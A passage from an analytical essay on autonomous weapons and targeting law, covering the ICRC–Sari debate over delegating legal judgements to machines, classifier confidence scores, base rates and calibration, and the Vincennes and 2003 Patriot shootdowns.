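The Harpy's share is fairly modest because the signal it detects is also the feature that defines the category of lawful targets. The SPICE-250 has to rely on visual features that military vehicles usually have, and must also keep tracking the right vehicle from detection to impact. Sari concedes that if the SPICE-250 adjusted its own target profiles as it learned, it would become hard to say whether it was still applying people's legal characterisation or making a new one.

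He counts the matching as part of the reliability assessment, which seems generous. A close match shows that a signal resembles an entry in the library, but not that the entry is correct or that the signal comes from a real radar rather than a decoy. People have to consider the possibility of a wrong entry or a decoy when they build the library and choose the area.

### Can a machine make part of the legal assessment?

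The ICRC holds that people may not delegate legal determinations to machines. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People must determine whether an attack is lawful. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but they may not make this determination.
2. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and strikes targets without further human intervention.
3. People must therefore make the legal assessments before activation, and each attack legally begins at that moment.
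4. Since users don't yet know what the weapon will strike, they must ensure that every strike it could make would be lawful, throughout the area and period of its operation. They must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes.
5. Users can only do this if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

To support the third step, the ICRC cites treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine. It wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, in places without civilians or civilian objects, and to cap the area, duration and number of strikes. It also wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A person's legal status can change within seconds, and to a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it.

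Sari accepts the second premise, that the duty to verify applies to the specific object the weapon will hit, and uses it to argue against the first. No such object exists yet when the weapon is activated, so nobody can complete the duty then, and the weapon must perform what remains. If the law reserved every legal determination for people, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not, since it proposes to ban only some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Sari concludes that the ICRC has to abandon the first premise.

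He also doubts that technical tasks can be separated from legal ones, because a weapon that collects sensor data and compares them with a profile is already doing part of what Article 57 requires. The article names the people who bear the duty but doesn't prescribe the tools they must use. A weapon that does not fire whenever a match is too weak treats the object as civilian, as the presumptions of civilian status require. Another lawyer, Damian Copeland, finds that words in the treaty such as "doubt" and "recognise" imply human thought, so a state could reserve those functions for people.

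In his shorter Lieber Institute article, Sari adds that the ICRC contradicts itself. The ICRC says that attackers must keep gathering and analysing information during an attack where feasible, and it opposes classifying objects as military objectives in advance because attackers must keep validating a target. Sari argues that if the attack starts at activation, a weapon that selects its own targets has to do this work itself after that point.

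The ICRC paper reserves two judgements for people, whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's processes are sufficient for the attack to comply with the law. A weapon can still match objects to a target description. A commander could decide before launch that anything emitting a certain signal in a certain area over the next two hours will be a lawful target, and that the weapon recognises this signal reliably enough. The weapon then picks out the specific target, but a person has made the legal determination, so the first premise doesn't outlaw every autonomous weapon.

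This works only for objects whose legal status is stable, which is why the ICRC wants to restrict targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC argues against classifying objects in advance but makes an exception "to some extent" for these objects, which Sari's shorter article omits. The ICRC also asks for a human supervisor who can, as far as feasible, follow events after activation and switch the weapon off.

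The reply answers the charge of inconsistency fairly well, but two problems remain. First, a duty to "ensure" that all possible strikes are lawful sounds much like the absolute duty that governments refused to accept in the 1970s, although the ICRC elsewhere asks only for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects. Second, if supervision isn't feasible, the ICRC relies on a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon, which limits the time in which a mistake can happen but leaves nobody checking the particular target.

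The ICRC and Sari also disagree less than it first appears. Sari would allow a weapon to perform all four tasks only if it can verify targets well enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. Someone must judge beforehand whether the weapon can verify targets well enough, and the ICRC reserves that judgement for people. Sari also accepts that, other things being equal, people must verify targets where they can feasibly do so with more confidence than a machine. The practical disagreement is mostly about objects whose use changes, such as a lorry that carries soldiers one day and vegetables the next. The ICRC would not allow autonomous weapons to be used against such objects, while Sari would decide based on how well a machine can distinguish military from civilian use.

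### Paragraphs 12A and 15C

The Geneva rolling text is compatible with both positions. In the version of 5 June 2026, paragraph 12A requires a responsible chain of command, "including ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". This could mean that a person must be accountable for the assessment, or that a person must carry out all of it. Sari, writing for the Lieber Institute, argues that only the first reading is tenable, because the second would outlaw the weapons that the draft is meant to regulate. But the paragraph also refers in particular to "the effects of" the identification, selection and engagement functions, which suggests a middle reading: a person must assess how the weapon will behave, but not necessarily each target. The ICRC could also accept this middle reading.

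Sari treats paragraph 15C, which requires functions to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, as setting a threshold for delegation. In this reading, a weapon may take over a verification task only if the operator can anticipate how it will perform the task and explain afterwards how it did so. That is a sensible minimum, but only the reliability requirement bears directly on whether the weapon's matches are correct. A weapon that dives on every matching signal, including those from decoys, is highly predictable and easy to explain.

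The ICRC considers the Geneva group's draft report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. It still wants an explicit ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule that limits other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

### Duties that arise after activation

The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Even a correctly identified launcher may be parked beside a block of flats, and nobody can estimate the harm or the advantage without knowing what the weapon will hit and what is nearby. Sari therefore argues that this rule, known as proportionality, applies only once the weapon has selected a target. Attackers must also minimise civilian harm and, if several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least. Sari thinks they can't complete these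 duties before activating the weapon either, and he offers three ways to design a weapon so that somebody or something still fulfils them.

One option is to return the decision to a person. The weapon sends what its sensors have found, and an operator makes the assessment before the weapon strikes. This takes time, and in Sari's view it largely defeats the purpose of using an autonomous weapon. It also needs a communications link, which the enemy may be jamming. The operator would be in much the same position as the officer with the lorry, able to judge only from what the weapon sends.

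Delegating the assessment to the weapon avoids the delay. But proportionality requires someone to weigh lives against military gains in a particular situation, and Sari reports near-universal agreement that current systems can't do this adequately.

The remaining option is to make the weapon disengage whenever a strike would raise a question it can't handle. This is technically the easiest option, but it would make the weapon much less useful. Damage to civilian objects also counts in the proportionality assessment, so the weapon would have to break off even if the only thing at risk was an empty civilian building, and in a town it might hardly ever fire.

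Disengagement also depends on the weapon's sensors detecting the problem. A munition that senses only radar emissions cannot detect civilians beside the antenna. The ICRC's proposal to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects has a similar aim, but it depends on people knowing who is in the area and on no civilians moving in afterwards, rather than on the weapon's sensors.

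### How certain an attacker must be

Sometimes an attacker does everything feasible and is still in doubt. If there was no drone to send and nobody to ask, the officer might have met her duty to investigate while knowing only the label. Article 57 doesn't specify how certain she must then be before she may attack, and states have adopted different standards.

Sari collects the main positions on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. The strictest is in the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, under which attackers must seek more information even if there is "only slight doubt". Many lawyers reject this as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial.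 The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief and excludes "mere speculation". According to Just Security, the American standard also requires the belief to be reasonable, so a sincere but careless attacker doesn't meet it.

"Near certainty" is a stricter standard from American policy. In 2013 the Obama administration required near certainty that the intended target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured in counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities. The government imposed this on itself as policy, and it isn't the general standard for attacks in war.

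Positive identification is also more a military procedure than a legal test. NATO defines it as recognizing an object from its observed characteristics with "reasonable certainty" that it is a valid military objective. Ekelhof notes that staff can sometimes establish it from a single intelligence source that doesn't show whether the object is lawful to attack. The officer therefore can't tell from a report of "positive identification" how many sources agreed or what they established.

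Of these standards, only Norway's translates readily into a number, and taken alone it is permissive. If a force made 100 attacks, each with a 51% chance that the target was lawful, it should expect to hit 49 unlawful targets. Presumably nobody intends that result, and the duty to keep looking for information would rule out many of those attacks. "Reasonable certainty" is less precise. It might mean 75% to one officer and 95% to another, and neither would notice the disagreement until they had to give a figure.

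Even so, most of the scholars Sari cites oppose a fixed threshold. He follows Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, who argue that the necessary certainty depends on the military advantage of an attack and the danger of misidentifying the target. A commander might reasonably accept more doubt about a launcher that seems ready to fire on a town than about one parked in a shed. The expert manuals likewise set no figure, and the test in one of them is whether the doubt would have made a reasonable attacker hold back. The ICRC objects to numbers because it thinks judgements about status, conduct and intent depend too much on context to be expressed in a formula.

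These are good arguments against writing 80% or 90% into a treaty, but an autonomous weapon still needs a number, because somebody must program how close a match has to be before the Harpy dives. Under a sliding standard, the right level would differ between a radar in the desert and one on the edge of a village, and the person who sets it doesn't know which of them the weapon will find. A cautious commander would choose a level strict enough for the most dangerous mistake the weapon could make in that area, and accept that it won't attack some targets that a person on the spot could lawfully have attacked.

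## What a confidence score says about a target

Suppose the officer gets a better display, and the label over the lorry now reads "rocket launcher, 90%". The 90% may be the program's detection rate, which is the share of real launchers it picks out, or a score for how well this image fits the launcher category. The probability that the lorry is a launcher can be far lower than either, but the officer could easily take the label to mean that nine in ten lorries labelled this way are launchers.

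### Where the number comes from

An image classifier typically computes a raw number for each type of object on its list, then converts these numbers into scores with a function called softmax. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by the total of the results. If the raw numbers are 4.0 for a launcher, 1.5 for a flatbed and 0.4 for a bus, the results are 54.6, 4.5 and 1.5. These add up to 60.6, so "launcher" scores 54.6/60.6, or 90%.

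Such scores always add up to 100%, as probabilities should, but *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) stresses that they are not guaranteed to match how often the classifier is right. The classifier would also give an ice-cream van three scores that add up to 100%, even though the list has no category for it.

The score also covers only the categories that developers chose, which may not include the one that matters. In 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. They had image recognition from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by searching drone video for objects. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a survivor said they were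 farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but even a perfect vehicle detector provides no evidence about who is inside.

### How rare launchers are

Even a sensor built to find launchers can't give the officer her probability by itself. She also needs the base rate, the share of objects on the road that are launchers. Bayes' rule combines the two:

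P(launcher | alarm) = P(alarm | launcher) × P(launcher) / P(alarm)

The vertical bar means "given", and P(alarm) is the probability of any alarm, true or false. In an invented example, a sensor examines 1,000 objects behind a front line, 20 of which are launchers. It raises an alarm for 90% of the launchers and 5% of the other objects.

- 20 × 0.90 = 18 launchers cause an alarm.
- 980 × 0.05 = 49 other objects also cause an alarm.
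- 18 / (18 + 49) = 27% of the alarms are launchers.

The sensor misjudges only 51 of the 1,000 objects, yet almost three-quarters of its alarms are false because harmless objects outnumber launchers 49 to 1. If 500 of the objects were launchers, the same sensor would produce 450 true alarms and 25 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be correct.

Some American planners apparently rely on this effect. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says people in the field have argued to her that if civilian ships have had time to leave a section of sea in wartime, algorithms that merely detect that something is there may be good enough. The argument is mathematically sound, but most of the confidence then comes from the assumption that civilians have left. A fishing boat that stayed behind would look like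 another enemy vessel, and the algorithm could not correct the assumption.

### What a second sensor adds

When an alarm has only a 27% chance of being correct, the officer will naturally ask for confirmation. If a second sensor with the same error rates checks the 67 objects that caused an alarm, its agreement is weaker evidence when it tends to make mistakes on the same objects as the first.

| Second sensor's errors | Launchers confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Share of confirmed alarms that are right |
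|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first sensor's | 18 × 0.90 = 16.2 | 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 | 16.2 / 18.65 = 87% |
| Identical, because it repeats every result | 18 | 49 | 18 / 67 = 27% |
| Half of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also fools the second | 18 × 0.90 = 16.2 | 24.5 + (24.5 × 0.05) = 25.7 | 16.2 / 41.9 = 39% |

In all three cases the officer's screen would show two sensors in agreement. That agreement can come from a common-cause error, as when an inflatable decoy with the right outline fools two cameras, or when two classifiers trained on the same mislabelled pictures make the same mistake about a flatbed. Two reports that go back to one intercepted phone call are closer to the case in the second row.

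Independence here means that, among objects that are not launchers, an error by one sensor doesn't change the chance of an error by the other. Independent sensors can still agree on most objects, because good sensors are usually both right. Testers can measure independence by showing both sensors the same flatbeds, buses and decoys and counting how often both mistake the same object for a launcher. Testing each sensor separately would give 90% and 5% in all three rows, so it wouldn't distinguish them.

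Requiring confirmation from the second sensor also means missing more launchers. If the sensors' errors are independent, both detect only about 16 of the 20 launchers, whereas the first alone found 18.

### Calibration

A classifier's scores can still be useful if someone has checked them against results. A classifier is calibrated if the objects it scores at 80% are correctly labelled 80% of the time, and likewise for every other score. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

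P(label is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

To measure it, testers run the classifier on objects whose true type they know, sort the results into bins by score, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct labels. A plot of these pairs is a reliability diagram, on which a calibrated classifier follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one number:

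ECE = sum over all bins of (share of results in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose 600 of 1,000 results have an average score of 95% and are right 90% of the time, while the other 400 average 75% and are right 60% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9 percentage points. The maximum calibration error is the largest single gap, which is 15 points here. Guo and colleagues consider this measure a better guide where the stakes are high.

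Calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. In the example with 20 launchers, a program that gave every object a 2% chance of being one would be perfectly calibrated but no help. The Brier score, which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports alongside the ECE, reveals this problem. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a launcher as 1 and anything else as 0, so lower is better. The program scores 0.0196, while the sensor scores 0.0152 if it gives the correct probabilities, 27% after an alarm and 0.2% without one.

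Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than an old five-layer one but much too confident. A simple fix called temperature scaling, which divides all the raw numbers by a constant chosen on held-out test data, worked well on most of their datasets. For example, dividing the lorry's 4.0, 1.5 and 0.4 by 2 would keep "launcher" as the top label but cut its score from 90% to 69%. But *VOLTA* (2026) cites a comparison in which two more recent types of network were both accurate and well calibrated.

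The repair assumes that the objects the system later classifies will resemble the test data. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that calibration methods in general make this assumption, whether developers apply them during training or afterwards. In war, the assumption can fail in at least two ways.

A confidence score that was calibrated in testing can be wrong in the field if the base rate changes. Developers often test on a set with plenty of launchers because they need examples. Suppose half the test images show launchers, and a score of 90% is perfectly calibrated on that set. That score is then nine times as common among launchers as among other objects. On a road where other objects outnumber launchers by 49 to 1, the odds that an object with this score is a launcher are 9 to 49, a probability of 16%. For the probability to reach 90% on that road, the score would need to be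 about 99.8%.

A confidence score can also mislead when targets look different from before. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on a test of an experimental target recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in 2021. The program did well at first, on images of a single missile taken from an oblique angle. On images of several missiles taken from almost directly above by a different sensor, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence stayed at 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

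Weather has similar effects. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) tested programs that combine satellite photographs with radar images to classify each pixel, and some of the strongest were overconfident under cloud, even though radar penetrates cloud. In an experiment on foggy street scenes in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), recalibration improved the confidence scores, but the detector still located objects less accurately. The same paper points out that a threshold tuned once on familiar data does not guarantee any particular miss rate in new conditions.

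According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), miscalibration in a new setting can also vary with an object's type, size and position in the image, so scores for launchers can be poorly calibrated even when average calibration is good. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested several ways to correct calibration on a standard set of military radar images. Two established methods improved the scores little or made them worse.

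Nobody at the front has a correctly labelled set of enemy vehicles to test a detector on. Its accuracy can be estimated from its average confidence on the new data, but *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) explains that this works only if the detector is still calibrated, which is itself in doubt. For Simpson's program, this method would have given an accuracy estimate of about 90%.

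### Published accuracy figures

Few figures on military image recognition are public, and most are several years old or come second-hand. According to Military Times, Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

Manson gave more detail in an interview with The Wire China about her 2026 book on Project Maven. Algorithms that had become good enough in the desert dropped to 30% accuracy or less in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine they failed to recognise tanks or objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The scores recovered after the Americans collected new satellite images and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms, but this took time. At sea, spray on a boat's only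 camera can interrupt tracking.

"Accuracy" can mean different things in these reports. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats an early claim that the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week into combat trials in the Middle East. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. The theatres differed, but the two figures could both be true even in one place, just as the invented sensor detects 90% of launchers although 73% of its alarms are false. A Ukrainian drone maker told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. That figure covers missed targets and doesn't show how many alarms are false.

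Current systems may be much better. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says Maven has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but its evidence mainly concerns speed and staffing. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, claims "high accuracy" in its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The agency has drawn up formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models under them, according to MeriTalk's *NGA expands Maven AI system in year of AI, Whitworth says*. However, Shabibi found no evidence that early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm, though the number of American strikes that Maven assisted remains classified.

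None of these figures gives the officer a detection rate, a false-alarm rate and a base rate for her road. Her superiors may not have told her what to do with a score either. Pierson (2026), a former NGA director for analysis, wants the military to adopt image recognition much faster, but she writes in *Sensing the Threat* that there is limited doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty in operations. She adds that an analyst may only need to know that something is a tank, while targeting can require telling a T-72 from a T-90, which takes finer training data that go out of date as enemies modify their equipment.

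### Noise, ignorance and old records

Some uncertainty comes from random measurement error. If a radar's position readings are typically off by 60 metres, and the errors are independent, the average of nine readings is typically off by 20 metres, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. More readings don't necessarily reduce uncertainty about the situation. For example, nine more pictures of a covered lorry from the same angle don't reveal whether there are pipes or rockets under the cover.

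A single percentage doesn't show whether uncertainty comes from ambiguous evidence or from a lack of evidence. An officer might state 50% after a long look at a vehicle whose features are ambiguous, or because nobody has looked at it. In the second case, one good photograph might be enough to identify the vehicle.

The age of a record creates this second kind of uncertainty. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 2% of recorded military sites change to civilian use each year, at a constant rate, and none change back. After ten years, 0.98^10, or about 82%, are still military, so about 18% of ten-year-old records are wrong even if every one was correct when it was made. After 20 years, about 33% are wrong. Real rates surely differ a lot between, say, an underground missile silo and a rented warehouse.

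A new image helps update an old record only if what it shows would be more likely in one case than the other. A satellite photograph of the building still standing changes nothing, because the building would be standing whether or not the soldiers had left. Military vehicles in the yard would be informative. Suppose they appear in 60% of images of sites still in use and 5% of images of converted ones. By Bayes' rule, the 82% probability that the site is still in use rises to 98% if the image shows vehicles and falls to 65% if it doesn't. An analyst who files an image of an empty yard as "no change observed" therefore discards evidence that the site is no longer in military use.

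### When the evidence is enough to act

Even a well-founded probability doesn't settle whether to attack. That also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the object is a lawful target. An attack has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong strike, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_missed target. Attacking is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C_wrong strike < p × C_missed target

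Rearranged, this gives

p > C_wrong strike / (C_wrong strike + C_missed target)

If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 90%. No doubly confirmed alarm in the table reaches it, not even the 87% from two independent sensors. A third independent alarm would raise the probability to 99%. For a ship's gun that defends against missiles over empty sea, the ratio may be reversed to 1 to 9, since a wasted burst does little harm and a missed missile may kill the crew. The threshold is then 10%. Norway's legal standard of "more likely than not", taken alone, implies that the two mistakes are equally bad.

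The threshold applies to p, the probability that the object is a launcher, and not to the score on the screen. A programmer might set a weapon to fire at a score of 90% because attacking the wrong object is nine times as bad as missing a launcher. On the officer's road, that setting could allow attacks on objects with a 16% chance of being launchers.

The officer can often wait and look again. Suppose a missed target counts as a loss of 1, a wrong strike counts as a loss of 9, and p is 95%. Attacking now has an expected loss of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, and never attacking has an expected loss of 0.95. She could instead ask for one more independent sensor with the same error rates and attack only if it agrees. She would then wrongly attack with probability 0.05 × 0.05 and wrongly let a launcher go with probability 0.95 × 0.10, for an expected loss of 0.0225 + 0.095, or about 0.12. Waiting is therefore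 better than either choice, even though 95% is above the threshold for attacking.

The lorry might drive off while she waits. If the chance of losing it is e, the expected loss from waiting is e × 0.95 + (1 − e) × 0.12, which is below 0.45 if e is less than about 40%. If p is below the threshold, she would hold fire anyway, so she loses little by looking again unless the sensor is needed elsewhere.

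More evidence is useful only if it could change the decision. If the operator starts with a 99% probability that the target is valid, a negative result from an extra sensor would lower it only to 91%, and she would still attack. A sensor that just repeats the first one's results doesn't help at any starting probability. The legal duty to do everything feasible to verify the target may still require her to use the extra sensor.

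Many people would object to the whole calculation because a ratio of 9 to 1 requires a common unit for a dead child and an escaped rocket launcher, and none exists. The ratio also gives every wrong strike the same weight, whether it hits an empty shed or a bus.

The usual reply is that anyone who sets a firing threshold has already chosen how much worse a wrong strike is than a missed target. A threshold of 80% implies that it is four times as bad, and 99% implies 99 times, whether or not anyone meant that. Writing the ratio down at least lets other people dispute it. An Inside Story reviewer of Manson's book makes the related point that the settings on AI-supported and autonomous weapons result from the choices of their designers and users.

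This reply works against somewho wants to set a threshold without discussing how bad each kind of error would be. It doesn't show that any particular ratio is defensible. It also fails against someone who follows an absolute rule, such as never firing near a hospital however certain the identification, because no finite ratio can express that rule. A programmer can mark the area around the hospital as a no-fire zone, but must still choose a threshold for the road outside it.

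## What an operator can check from the screen

To check a claim on the screen, an operator needs either the raw data behind it or independent evidence about the same object, meaning evidence that would not be wrong for the same reason. She also needs time to examine it before she has to decide, and the knowledge to interpret it. Holding fire to wait for a drone doesn't help if it arrives in twelve minutes and she has ten. An infrared picture of a lorry won't help her tell whether it is a rocket launcher if she has never seen a launcher in infrared.

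Raw data and independent evidence catch different mistakes. The operator could see from the individual radar detections that the track ran through a crossroads, where the program may have swapped two lorries. But she would need a source other than the radar, such as a camera or a soldier beside the road, to discover that the radar's north alignment was wrong, because that error would put every detection off by the same angle.

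Air defence provides some of the best public evidence on how these conditions work in practice. Crews identify aircraft from processed data, often within minutes. When they shoot down the wrong aircraft, governments usually investigate, sometimes with recordings of the data the crew had.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz and killed the roughly 290 people on board. The Airbus was climbing inside its assigned air corridor and transmitting a civilian code, but key members of the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Analysts who read the ship's data tapes for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that its Aegis combat system had the airliner's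 climb, position and code right.

The crew believed Flight 655 was an F-14 mainly because of an identification signal. An aircraft's transponder can answer a ship's query in one of several modes. Any aircraft can answer in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 answered in Mode III throughout, but about four minutes before the launch, the ship's identification supervisor reported a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

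The operator had selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners share with the Iranian air force, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the zone from which his separate identification unit accepted replies stayed over the airfield, because an operator had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a reply from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have reached the ship. The investigators concluded that he had attributed such a reply to the airliner, but they could not establish which aircraft had sent it.

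The crew could have caught this mistake from their consoles, because the readouts drew on the main combat system, which never linked a Mode II code to the airliner. After the supervisor's report, the tactical information coordinator, who kept the command team informed, challenged the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply. This was a sensible check, made with several minutes to spare, and the result counted against an F-14, but he remained convinced that the aircraft was one. Another operator then tagged the track "F-14" on the large display, where everyone could see the label but not the evidence for it.

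Later, when the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, the coordinator began reporting that it was descending. It was climbing, from about 11,000 feet to almost 13,000 by the time of the launch. The large screens in front of the captain showed position, course and speed but could not show real-time altitude, which appeared on small readouts at the individual consoles. The captain's air-warfare adviser did not look at the readout directly in front of him before passing the report on. He later said he had "no reason to doubt" his operators.

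The investigators never fully explained the mistake. The coordinator may have read out the range, which was falling, and listeners took it for the altitude, or he may have confused the two himself. Navy medical specialists suggested that under stress he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. The crew's recollections were of little help. One crew member firmly recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

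Some independent evidence was available from the frigate USS Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 nautical miles away. The frigate's captain judged that the aircraft was no threat. Two of his crew recalled thinking it was an Iranian pilgrimage flight and said they had told an officer, but the officer did not remember this. On the Vincennes, an officer noticed the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge him.

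Two other checks were also weak. The identification supervisor consulted a list of commercial flights, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. The ship also broadcast repeated warnings on emergency frequencies and received no answer. The investigators thought that the pilot probably wasn't listening, because he was busy with the climb and two air traffic control units, and that the warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they were meant for. Since an airliner was also quite likely not to answer, the silence was poor evidence of an attack.

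A superior officer's approval added no evidence about the aircraft's identity either. The admiral in charge of the regional task force agreed that the Vincennes could engage, provided it warned the aircraft first, but he had no usable real-time data link to the ship and so could not verify that the aircraft was an F-14.

Officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much checking was reasonable. The airliner flew for only seven minutes, and the captain heard of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats with a jammed gun, in a ship turning so hard that books fell off the desks. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and his decision. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, nevertheless censured the air-warfare adviser because a quick look at the readout would have exposed the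 error. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement for the U.S. Department of Defense that nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle. But he agreed that someone should confirm a report that changes the captain's understanding of the situation just as he is about to fire.

It is less certain that the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack, and an attacker could disguise its transponder code. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data. The captain had already refused his adviser's request to fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar emissions typical of a fighter, which supports Fogarty's view. Contrary evidence could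 apparently still sway him, and the correct altitude would have been a substantial piece of it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

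On the night of 22 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Patriot crew's screen had shown the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. They queried the track's transponder, got no answer and fired in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry.

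The symbol was wrong because the software's criteria were too broad. They covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and the descending Tornado's flight profile matched them. The lack of a transponder reply was also one of the criteria, so when the crew queried the transponder and got no reply, that did not independently confirm the symbol.

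That evidence was misleading because the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Some power failures triggered no cockpit warning, so the pilot and navigator didn't know about the fault. There were procedures for returning without a working transponder, but a crew could follow them only if they knew it had failed.

The British inquiry identified other checks that might have prevented the attack:

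- **A simpler transponder code.** The battery could query the encrypted Mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry considered this a contributory factor. But a power failure that silenced the whole transponder would presumably have silenced Mode 1 as well.
- **A wider picture of the airspace.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that better information about other flights would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.
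- **Waiting.** If the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Waiting was the only one of these open to the crew at the time, and it would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. Their training had also taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found they had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. That seems fair to the crew, but it means an operator could follow every rule and still have no good way to check whether the label was correct.

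The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, found that the encrypted transponder system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises. It also noted that Patriot operated largely automatically, as it would need to against a heavy missile attack, even though almost everything in the Iraqi sky was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. The two aircraft it wrongly shot down represent one per 20,500 sorties, but two of its 11 engagements, or 18%. A crew that knew only the rate per sortie would not have guessed that nearly one in five of its targets was friendly.

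After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to give people more control by having batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. The engineering psychologist John Hawley, who later assessed the incidents for the army, recounts what happened next in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Electromagnetic interference made the radar report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. A launcher became ready and fired at once. The interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

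In the F/A-18 case, the crew's data showed a missile that wasn't there, whereas in the Tornado case the data mislabeled a real aircraft. Hawley doubts that the F/A-18 launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft. Watching the same track for longer might not have exposed the interference, but a different kind of sensor, or the same radar in a place without interference, probably would have. The standby procedure delayed the shot but added no evidence about the track. The director could still have found out which mode the batteries were in before he gave the order.

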